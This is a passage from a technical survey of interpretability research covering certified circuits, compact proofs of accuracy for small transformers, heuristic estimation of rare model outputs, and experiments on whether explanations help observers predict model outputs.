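The ordinary search took less than half a second on every task, while finding a circuit for CIFAR-10 with proved patching-robustness took about 90 minutes. Between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits passed the check for patching-robustness. The networks are very small by current standards, and the one for digits has 10,479 parameters.

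A circuit fails if even one input in the balls breaks the tolerance, so ordinary circuits could still be right for most inputs near the known images despite their low pass rates. The ordinary search also never tried altered images, and one that did might have found more robust circuits. The pass rate also depends on how agreement is measured. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to keep the correct class ahead of its closest rival by half the original margin, 73% of the ordinary digit circuits passed.

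Larger regions require larger circuits. For the digits, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average size of the proved circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 units. For the runway task, a radius of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters on average. A circuit that large is almost the whole model, so it hardly explains anything.

### Different circuits can pass the same proof

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Its six units are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0, where ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines all six units with XOR. Equal values cancel, so its output is always x₂.

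| Grade | Requirement, besides agreeing with the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the agreement | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the agreement | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit agrees with the model | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is only locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel out, so removing both leaves a working circuit. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five units as their example of quasi-minimality, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

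Higher grades of minimality generally require more checks. The number of checks needed for a quasi-minimal circuit grows with the logarithm of the number of components, while the number for a locally minimal circuit can grow with the square. If adding components to a circuit can never break its agreement with the model, a single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds for a combined test of input- and patching-robustness, under some assumptions about the regions.

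The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both match the model on every possible input, but they describe different computations: one copies x₂, while the other recovers it by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. A reader can predict the output equally well from either. A proof that a circuit agrees with the model throughout a region can therefore support correct predictions there without identifying a unique mechanism.

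### A certificate for the explanation itself

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but offers a different guarantee. Researchers find a circuit from a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and a slightly different set can produce a different circuit. The guarantee is about whether a component keeps its place in the circuit after a few changes to that set.

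The method deletes each example with some probability, finds a circuit from the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if the results show, with high confidence, that the component would appear in more than a share τ of such circuits. Changing one example affects a run only if the run keeps that example. If p is the probability of deletion, r changes can therefore alter the component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. The component is sure to keep a majority as long as

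τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5.

For the image networks, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. One change can lower the share by at most 0.4, which leaves it at 0.55 or more, so the certificate covers adding, removing or replacing one of the 50 photographs. For one task with the language model GPT-2 Small, it covers 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but this requires p = 0.99, so each run uses only about one prompt on average.

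The paper's theorem also states that the decision to certify a component stays the same, but the proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. One change could lower a component's share from 0.96 to 0.6, which is still a majority but too low for the method to keep the component in the circuit.

In either version, the guarantee covers only the explanation. It doesn't limit the model's outputs for any input, so a model with a dangerous flaw could have perfectly stable circuits. The method can handle larger networks than those of Hadad and colleagues because it only has to rerun the search for circuits, without proving anything about the model's outputs.

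Certified circuits can be poor guides to what the model does. Anani and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong. The full model classified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits, each tested only on photographs of its own class, averaged 94%. The circuits and the model must therefore have given different answers on most of the photographs, so someone who used the circuits to predict the model's answers would usually have been wrong. Anani and colleagues take the high accuracy as evidence that the circuits capture the right concepts, but a circuit that always answered with its own class would score 100% on this test.

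### From agreement to a bound on behaviour

A proof that a circuit agrees with the model does not show that the model behaves well. If the model makes a dangerous mistake somewhere in the region, a faithful circuit will make roughly the same mistake. The whole model is also a circuit, and its perfect agreement with itself rules out no behaviour. The proof may not even establish which class the model chooses, because a tolerance of 2 on the correct class's score can be enough for another class to score higher.

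To bound the model's behaviour, the verifier also needs a second proof, about the circuit's outputs. If the circuit's score for the correct class is at least 3 throughout the region and the tolerance is 2, the model's score is at least 1. But the verifier already has to analyse the full model to prove the agreement, so it could check the model's score directly. Using the circuit might save time when checking many properties of the same region, since each further check could use the smaller network.

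Formally sufficient explanations avoid this problem because they are proofs about the model's own answer. They guarantee that the answer stays the same, but not that it is correct. If the model has misclassified a stop sign, a sufficient explanation guarantees that it will give the same wrong answer for every other input in the region.

The usefulness of both kinds of proof also depends on how many future inputs fall inside the region. Hadad and colleagues did not measure this for their balls, but the number is probably very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can change some pixels at the edge of a stroke by nearly 1, about 100 times the radius in the digit experiment. The shifted digit is then outside the ball. Hadad and colleagues also centred the balls on images that the model classified correctly, whereas a safety researcher would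 most like to know about the roughly 5% of test digits that it gets wrong.

Suppose a proof rules out failures inside a region that contains a share c of future inputs. Without further evidence, the model could fail on every input outside the region, so the proof shows only that the overall failure rate is at most 1 − c. With the highest average coverage in the anchor experiments, 28.6%, the bound would be 71.4%. To match the 0.3% bound from a thousand tests without a failure, a local proof would have to cover 99.7% of future inputs. Local proofs are therefore most useful when the inputs that matter are known in advance to lie close together. To support broader claims, researchers have tried to prove bounds over a model's whole input distribution.

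## Proofs that cover every input

Running a model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but language models have far too many possible inputs for this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small network solves its task, then used that explanation to prove that the network answers at least a certain share of all inputs correctly. The proof takes far less computation than running the network on every input, but it requires an explanation of the whole network, not just of one output.

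### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has about 8,300 parameters and a single attention layer, which weighs the numbers in the sequence and combines information from them. The network then scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so Gross and colleagues could check every one and compare each proved bound with the true accuracy.

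Researchers examined one network's weights and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Attending to a number then raises that number's score more than any other number's score. This copying is reliable for numbers above about 6, and only about one sequence in 7,000 has all four numbers at 6 or lower. The order of the numbers has little effect, and neither does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses attention. Measurements on the other 150 networks fitted this explanation.

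Given the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, such a network puts nearly all its attention on 50 and outputs 50. An instance explanation could describe exactly this and be completely faithful. But for 49, 50, 49, 49, the same rule puts only about 53% of the attention on 50 and the other 47% on 49. The output now also depends on how strongly the network copies each number and on small components that hardly affected the first output. The explanation of the first output contains no information about either. Gross and colleagues had to measure the mechanism across every possible input number to prove anything about all sequences.

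### Turning the mechanism into a bound

Their proofs have two parts. One is a computation C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all,

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy.

If C returns 0.95 for a trained network, that network is at least 95% accurate. The argument for this is short and applies to every network with this architecture, so nearly all of the proof's length is the record of running C. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C, and call the proof compact if it needs far fewer operations than running the network on every input.

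The account of the mechanism guides the design of C by suggesting which inputs to treat together and which parts of the network to approximate. But the inequality must hold even for a network that works in some other way, so C can't depend on the account being right. For every part that the account leaves out, C uses the worst values that could occur, whereas patching uses zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. If the network still gives the correct answer with the worst values, it must also give it with the real ones. A mistaken account can therefore weaken the bound but not make it false.

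The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) operations. It doesn't use any explanation of how the network works.

A second proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average of what the numbers contribute. The network therefore does no worse on a sequence that mixes several smaller numbers than on the worst of certain simpler sequences. For example, it gets 12, 50, 31, 7 right if it gets all of the simpler sequences right, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. Since order has little effect, C can assume the worst about it instead of checking each order. Every case then depends on only three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are.

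A still shorter proof had to avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. The network pays very little attention to numbers far below the largest, so C can group those numbers and assume each does as much harm as the worst of them. This sub-cubic proof uses more of the mechanism and makes more worst-case assumptions.

| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
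|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions were right. For brute force, these are all 64 scores on each of the 64⁴ sequences. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They take this as evidence that shortening a proof requires understanding the model.

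Testing gives a tighter bound here. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would contain about eight errors for an average network, which puts the error rate below about 0.14% with 95% confidence. The cubic proof only puts it below 4.7%. But the proof doesn't carry that 5% chance of being wrong, and it shows that the network answers correctly on every sequence it covers, so it is also a worst-case bound for them.

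### How small errors add up to an empty bound

The drop from 95.3% to 70.2% comes from adding up worst cases that can't happen together. A verifier that tracks the range of each unit separately has the same problem. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y to a score and another contributes +y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the worst case for each part gives −10.

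Gross and colleagues avoid some of this by shifting the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, both parts and the bound become 0. Without this step, the accuracy they could prove with the sub-cubic method fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The step works because they know how the two parts are related. For much of the unexplained part of a trained network, nobody knows of such a relation. Suppose the explained parts give the correct answer a lead of 2 over its closest rival, and 1,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the terms will mostly cancel, and their total will typically be about 0.3 in size. But they could subtract as much as 10, so a proof can't rule out that the rival wins. Worst cases also multiply from layer to layer. If each of five layers could multiply an error by ten, the proof has to allow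 for an error 100,000 times larger, even if errors hardly grow in practice.

Something similar happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices together. Almost all of the product lies along a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number being attended to and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Proofs that kept only this direction and carefully limited the remaining error still gave an accuracy bound of 67.5%. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound was trivial. Using a cruder limit on the direct path's leftover error also lowered one bound from 63.3% to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

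They regard these compounding errors as the main obstacle to compact proofs. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the explanation was more faithful, in networks whose attention lay closer to a single direction. But they suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the leftover noise doesn't build up. If so, even an excellent explanation of a large model might not support a useful proof, because the proof would also have to account for everything the explanation leaves out.

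### Compact proofs for other networks

The networks that find the largest number have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of simple units that most transformers contain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 units turn one into the other.

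Yip and colleagues found that each unit works like one of the rectangles that students use to approximate the area under a curve. Added together, the units approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where the integral runs over a full circle, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency that the network has learned. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. The unexplained part is the gap between the rectangles and the true area. The curve that matters is never steeper than 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit how large the gap can be, and nobody has to run the layer on all the possible pairs. This gives an informative bound on the error in the layer's output, though not on the accuracy of the network.

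Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks have one hidden layer and combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. They built an idealised network that follows their account of the mechanism exactly, and calculated its lead, which is the gap between its score for the correct answer and the next-highest score. They then limited how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every pair where the lead is larger than this difference. The idealised network is symmetric in a way that gives it the same lead on every pair, so a single run is enough to find it.

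Of the 100 trained networks, 45% had a proved accuracy of at least 95%, and the proofs ran about three times faster than brute force. Trying to prove a bound also exposed gaps in the explanation. About half of the networks got a bound of 0%, and closer inspection showed that many of these departed from the explanation in specific ways. Excluding the networks that did so raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%.

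Proofs based on other researchers' earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. Those researchers had supported their explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the results. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. But they don't treat a bound of 0% as a refutation, because a tighter proof might have given a higher bound.

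Published compact proofs still concern one-layer networks like these, trained on tasks with an exact mathematical definition. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe getting informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff apply verifiers to language models such as GPT-2, but only one layer at a time and for inputs close to individual sentences, because the verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

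### Replacing the worst case with a best guess

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume that leftover errors behave typically, rather than assuming the worst. In the example with 1,000 unexplained terms, if the signs are independent, the chance that the terms overturn a lead of 2 is about one in ten billion. The worst case is still possible, but we would have no reason to expect it.

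Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) aim to make this kind of reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless someone gives an argument that they are related. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. The main difference from a proof is that new arguments can push the guess up or down, whereas a proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later.

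The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* shows how large the gain could be, using the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if a model's output meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model until catastrophes appear would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

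The error can be just as large. If outputs that meet the first condition always meet the other two, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A good estimator would revise the estimate once someone pointed out this connection, but until then nothing about the estimate shows that it is wrong. Random tests have a known chance of misleading us, such as 5%, but for heuristic estimates that chance is generally unknown.

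It is also unclear what makes an estimator good. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any estimator can accept the sound uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An estimator that can predict that its estimates will usually be too low should already have raised them. A natural formalisation requires the errors to average zero over a family of problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* reports that this formalisation ran into difficulties even with small, simple sets of arguments, so the researchers rejected it and left the correct definition open.

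### Outputs too rare to sample

An estimator could be useful for safety well before anyone settles these questions, because it might estimate the frequency of failures that no test has produced. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. Given a source of inputs D, a model M and a test C that returns 1 for the output of interest, the task is to estimate

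Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

If the probability of a behaviour is much lower than 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no cases of it, so we can't tell from the sample whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of this problem, estimating the probability that a language model's top prediction is a particular word or word fragment.

One approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare output. Another, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, draws them more often, and gives each one less weight to compensate. If it draws some inputs 1,000 times as often as D would, it counts each as a thousandth of a case. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. So the most accurate estimates came from searching for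 examples of the failure, and a search can miss a kind of input that nobody thought to look for. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking each rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, one input in ten might raise the target output's score to a first level, and one in ten of those might reach the next. Seven such steps give a probability of one in ten million. The paper also proposes a way to score the estimates, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste effort on a false alarm.

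### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center made random sampling the benchmark for its estimates. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights, and people don't have to understand it as long as the estimator can use it.

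The estimator must also be "mechanistic". The researchers haven't defined this formally, but the idea is that the estimator may not assume that outputs it hasn't computed resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple argument suggests an average output of 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it still uses an average of 0 for the inputs that weren't run. To reach 1, it needs an explanation of why the network outputs 1 in general. On this view, individual outputs, however many, don't support any conclusion about the rest without an explanation of what all the outputs have in common.

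The first results were for mathematical problems with random ingredients. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists several on which the methods are competitive with sampling, including random logic puzzles. Later, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any inputs. They start with a normal distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes its averages, its correlations and, optionally, some finer statistics for more accuracy.

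They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments with 256 units per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

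The advantage was especially large for rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 random samples, the method had a typical error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many random samples would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

These guarantees are averages over random weights, so they do not bound the error for any particular network, even one with random weights. Trained weights are also far from random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and leaves trained networks to later work.

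The Alignment Research Center's work on trained networks also shows how far away they are. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with 10 parameters, the researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. They roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 parameters, the largest they believe they more or less understand. In the next network they studied closely, which has 432 parameters, they identified several units that track the largest numbers so far. But they could not use this to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy competitively with sampling, and they would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

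A trained network might also contain structure that nobody can find by inspecting the finished weights. An Alignment Research Center researcher notes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If someone scrambled a network this way, inspecting its weights would not help an estimator. The proposed answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The researcher admits that they do not yet fully understand how to find and use such structure in any non-trivial problem.

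Estimates also need a description of the inputs. The random networks received inputs from a normal distribution, but no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. The researcher plans to learn about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically, reasoning that training may have optimised the model to look safe but nothing has optimised the inputs to do so. Such an estimate could include failures that have never occurred, but only on the kinds of input that the description covers.

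## Experiments on predicting models from feature attributions

Researchers cannot yet prove useful bounds for large trained networks, but they can test whether explanations improve predictions. In a typical experiment, an observer sees some of a model's outputs with attributions or similar explanations, then predicts its outputs on other inputs. These experiments measure average accuracy, so even a large improvement would not establish a limit on how often the model could fail. Most experiments have found small improvements or none, but a few have found large ones.

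### Two prediction tasks

In forward simulation, an observer predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. This tests whether explanations of single outputs together give the observer a general understanding of the model. In counterfactual simulation, the observer predicts the output for an altered version of the explained input, which tests what the observer can learn about a similar case from a single explanation.

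Both tasks need a comparison with predictions made without explanations. If a model classifies film reviews correctly 90% of the time, anyone who can read a review can predict the model's output with about 90% accuracy. A score of 90% with explanations would then be no evidence that the explanations helped. The simulatability gain corrects for this.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, so always guessing the true answer scores only 50%. When they asked people to predict an output, they never showed the explanation of that output, because it can reveal the output. LIME, for example, displays its own estimate of the model's output.

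### Tests on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, using brief film reviews and census records. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Across both tasks, 39 tests produced 2,166 responses.

Without explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census records. LIME raised their accuracy on census records by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. On reviews it added only 1 point, give or take 10. In counterfactual tests, showing students the most similar of the model's stored examples, called prototypes, added 9.5 points. This requires a specially built model, so it can't explain an existing one.

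No other method clearly helped. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one of them would look significant by chance even if no explanation worked, so the two positive results are tentative. The null results are also tentative, because many of the intervals include gains of 10 points.

An explanation can leave out what an observer needs to predict a model's output. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its rating for an altered version in which "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The anchor for the original rating was the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new sentence. LIME gave all three changed words tiny weights, which suggested that the rating would stay positive. The rating became negative, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted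 this correctly.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not indicate how much an explanation helped students make correct predictions. For reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, and the range for census records was similar. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

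Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. To reduce this problem, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave 173 participants one test review after every two training reviews. Participants could also edit each review and watch the model's output change. In training, highlights showed the attributions and updated with each edit. The average participant saw the model's output on about 225 different texts.

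The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this, so participants couldn't predict the models' outputs just by knowing the right answers. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then edited the review to try to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience it described. One model was linear, adding up a weight for each word, and the other used the language model BERT.

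| Model | Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Drop in confidence at test | Outputs flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
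| BERT | Word weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT | The same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved participants' guesses, even for the linear model. They saw only the weights of words in the training reviews, shown as highlights, and would have had to remember them and add them up.

The editing task did reveal differences. Participants clearly used the highlights, since the top fifth of highlighted words received 32% to 49% of deletions and substitutions. But training with LIME or Integrated Gradients did not make their edits more effective once the highlights were removed. The clearest benefit came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other reviews, together with the 20 words it most strongly associated with each class. The linear model describes BERT's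 behaviour across many reviews, so it does not explain an individual output. It helped participants manipulate BERT, but it did not help them guess BERT's outputs.

### When heatmaps help

For images, attributions are usually heatmaps that highlight influential regions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six heatmap methods with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without heatmaps. Each method had about 30 participants per task.

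One comparison group saw no heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps that depended only on the image, not the model, to control for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. The two groups did about equally well.

The heatmaps helped on two of the three tasks. The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people without heatmaps predicted its outputs with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for people who had trained with the best method, Grad-CAM. The second model distinguished two families of leaves, and SmoothGrad heatmaps raised accuracy from 78.6% to 86.3%. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and none of the six methods significantly improved predictions.

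The husky result is the best evidence here that people can learn a general rule from explanations of single outputs. But the model had one simple bias, and participants still mispredicted its output for about one image in six.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed for foxes because they show which part of an image influenced the model, but not which property of that part mattered. A highlight on snow makes the rule fairly obvious, whereas a highlight on a fox's ear doesn't show whether its shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict usefulness, and the visual complexity of the heatmaps did not explain the failure. However, heatmaps failed on only one task, so something else about that task could be responsible.

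### Language models as observers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so ALMANACS uses GPT-4 as the observer. Mills and colleagues tested explanations of two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about 12 topics related to safety, such as power seeking and self-preservation. Each question is a written scenario with five slots filled in by phrases. Some phrases in the test questions never appear in the training questions, so GPT-4 can't always rely on cases it has seen. The scenarios stay the same, so this is a limited test of out-of-distribution prediction.

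For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions from the same scenario, with the model's probability of answering yes and an explanation for each. The four kinds of explanation were Integrated Gradients, attention scores, the model's own stated reasons, and similar questions that received a different answer. If the true probability is y and the prediction is p, the error is

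y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

This error is zero for a perfect prediction and about 0.08 for a prediction of 50% when the true probability is 70%. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for the smaller model and 0.08 for the larger one. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the smaller model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the larger one, depending on the method, so no method reliably helped. Ten human labellers who made predictions for a subset of the questions also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations.

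*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found larger gains from some attributions. In its experiment, GPT-5-mini predicted how three language models would answer a second question about a passage, given their answer to a first. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, naming the sentence that had most influenced the first answer increased exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word or word fragment changed exact matches by −1.1 to +0.6 points.

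It is unclear how much of the gain from sentences reflects information about the models. A highlighted sentence might help GPT-5-mini answer the second question correctly, which would help it predict any model that usually answers correctly. Hong and Roth checked for this with the models' written reasoning by swapping in reasoning from a different model, and much of the benefit remained. In another test, they trained a small model to imitate each language model, and adding attributions to its training did not consistently help.

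### Why explanations often fail to help

A null result can occur because the explanation lacks the necessary information, because the observer doesn't use it, or because the task is too easy or too hard to reveal a benefit. The theorems on attributions make the first cause plausible, but they cannot show that it produced a particular experiment's result.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use the information they have about a model, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants and a linear model of apartment prices. Some participants saw the model's formula, with either two or eight input features, and others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's outputs, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even though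 they could have calculated each answer from the numbers on the screen.

Seeing the formula also made people less likely to correct a large mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference between people who did and didn't see the formula almost disappeared. This suggests that the extra detail had distracted those who saw it.

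*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the information in the explanations while keeping their format the same. In the experiment, 200 people saw jagged curves and predicted the labels given by a simulated AI. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap either marked this stretch exactly or was shifted to one side, so that it overlapped the stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants could see the heatmaps during the test, because the position of the stretch did not reveal the label.

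Average accuracy was 69.0% with exact heatmaps and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% with the shifted ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions got worse as the heatmaps lost information, although the drop from 100% to 85% overlap was too uncertain to confirm. Even with exact heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and many of the others stayed near chance. Averages can hide this split between people who work out how to use an explanation and people who don't.

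This recent study refines the older findings without overturning them. It also supports the earlier finding about ratings, since 37% of people in the group with 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The study had no group without heatmaps, so Baer and colleagues can't tell whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading.

To check whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation, Mills and colleagues built an artificial model whose workings they knew. A vague description of this model reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the model's exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 therefore more likely failed to benefit from explanations of the real models because information was missing. But the check is incomplete because both descriptions covered the whole artificial model rather than single outputs. In the main test, GPT-4 also received the attributions only as lists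 of the 25 highest-scoring words or word fragments, regardless of whether their scores were positive or negative, so some useful information may have been lost.

A task is too easy if the observer can predict the model without learning anything about it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that this often happens when language models act as observers. On several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the class names predicted over 70% of a model's outputs, even though the model was wrong on half of the test cases. Always giving the true answer would score 50%, so these observers must have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes. For three of the four observers, explanations added only small gains. The gains were clearest on a harder task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

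Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" stops observers from solving the task directly, but a high score may then show only that the explanation revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues tried a fake explanation that only named the predicted class, and it beat all the real concept-based explanations because it gave observers this information.

The hotel reviews may have had the opposite problem. People guessed the models' outputs only slightly better than chance, and knowing a little about which words matter may not be enough to predict a model's output on a whole review. The editing task was more sensitive because an editor can lower a model's confidence by changing a few influential words, without knowing how all the words combine.

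To separate these possibilities, an experiment could use a model with known workings and explanations that contain known amounts of information. It would also need a group that gets no explanations, a group that gets uninformative ones, and a task that people find neither trivial nor nearly impossible. If even complete explanations did not help, the problem would lie with the observer or the format. If complete explanations helped but standard attributions did not, the attributions would probably be missing something the observer needs. Each of the experiments described here has some of these controls, but none has all of them.

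## Experiments on predicting models from their own explanations

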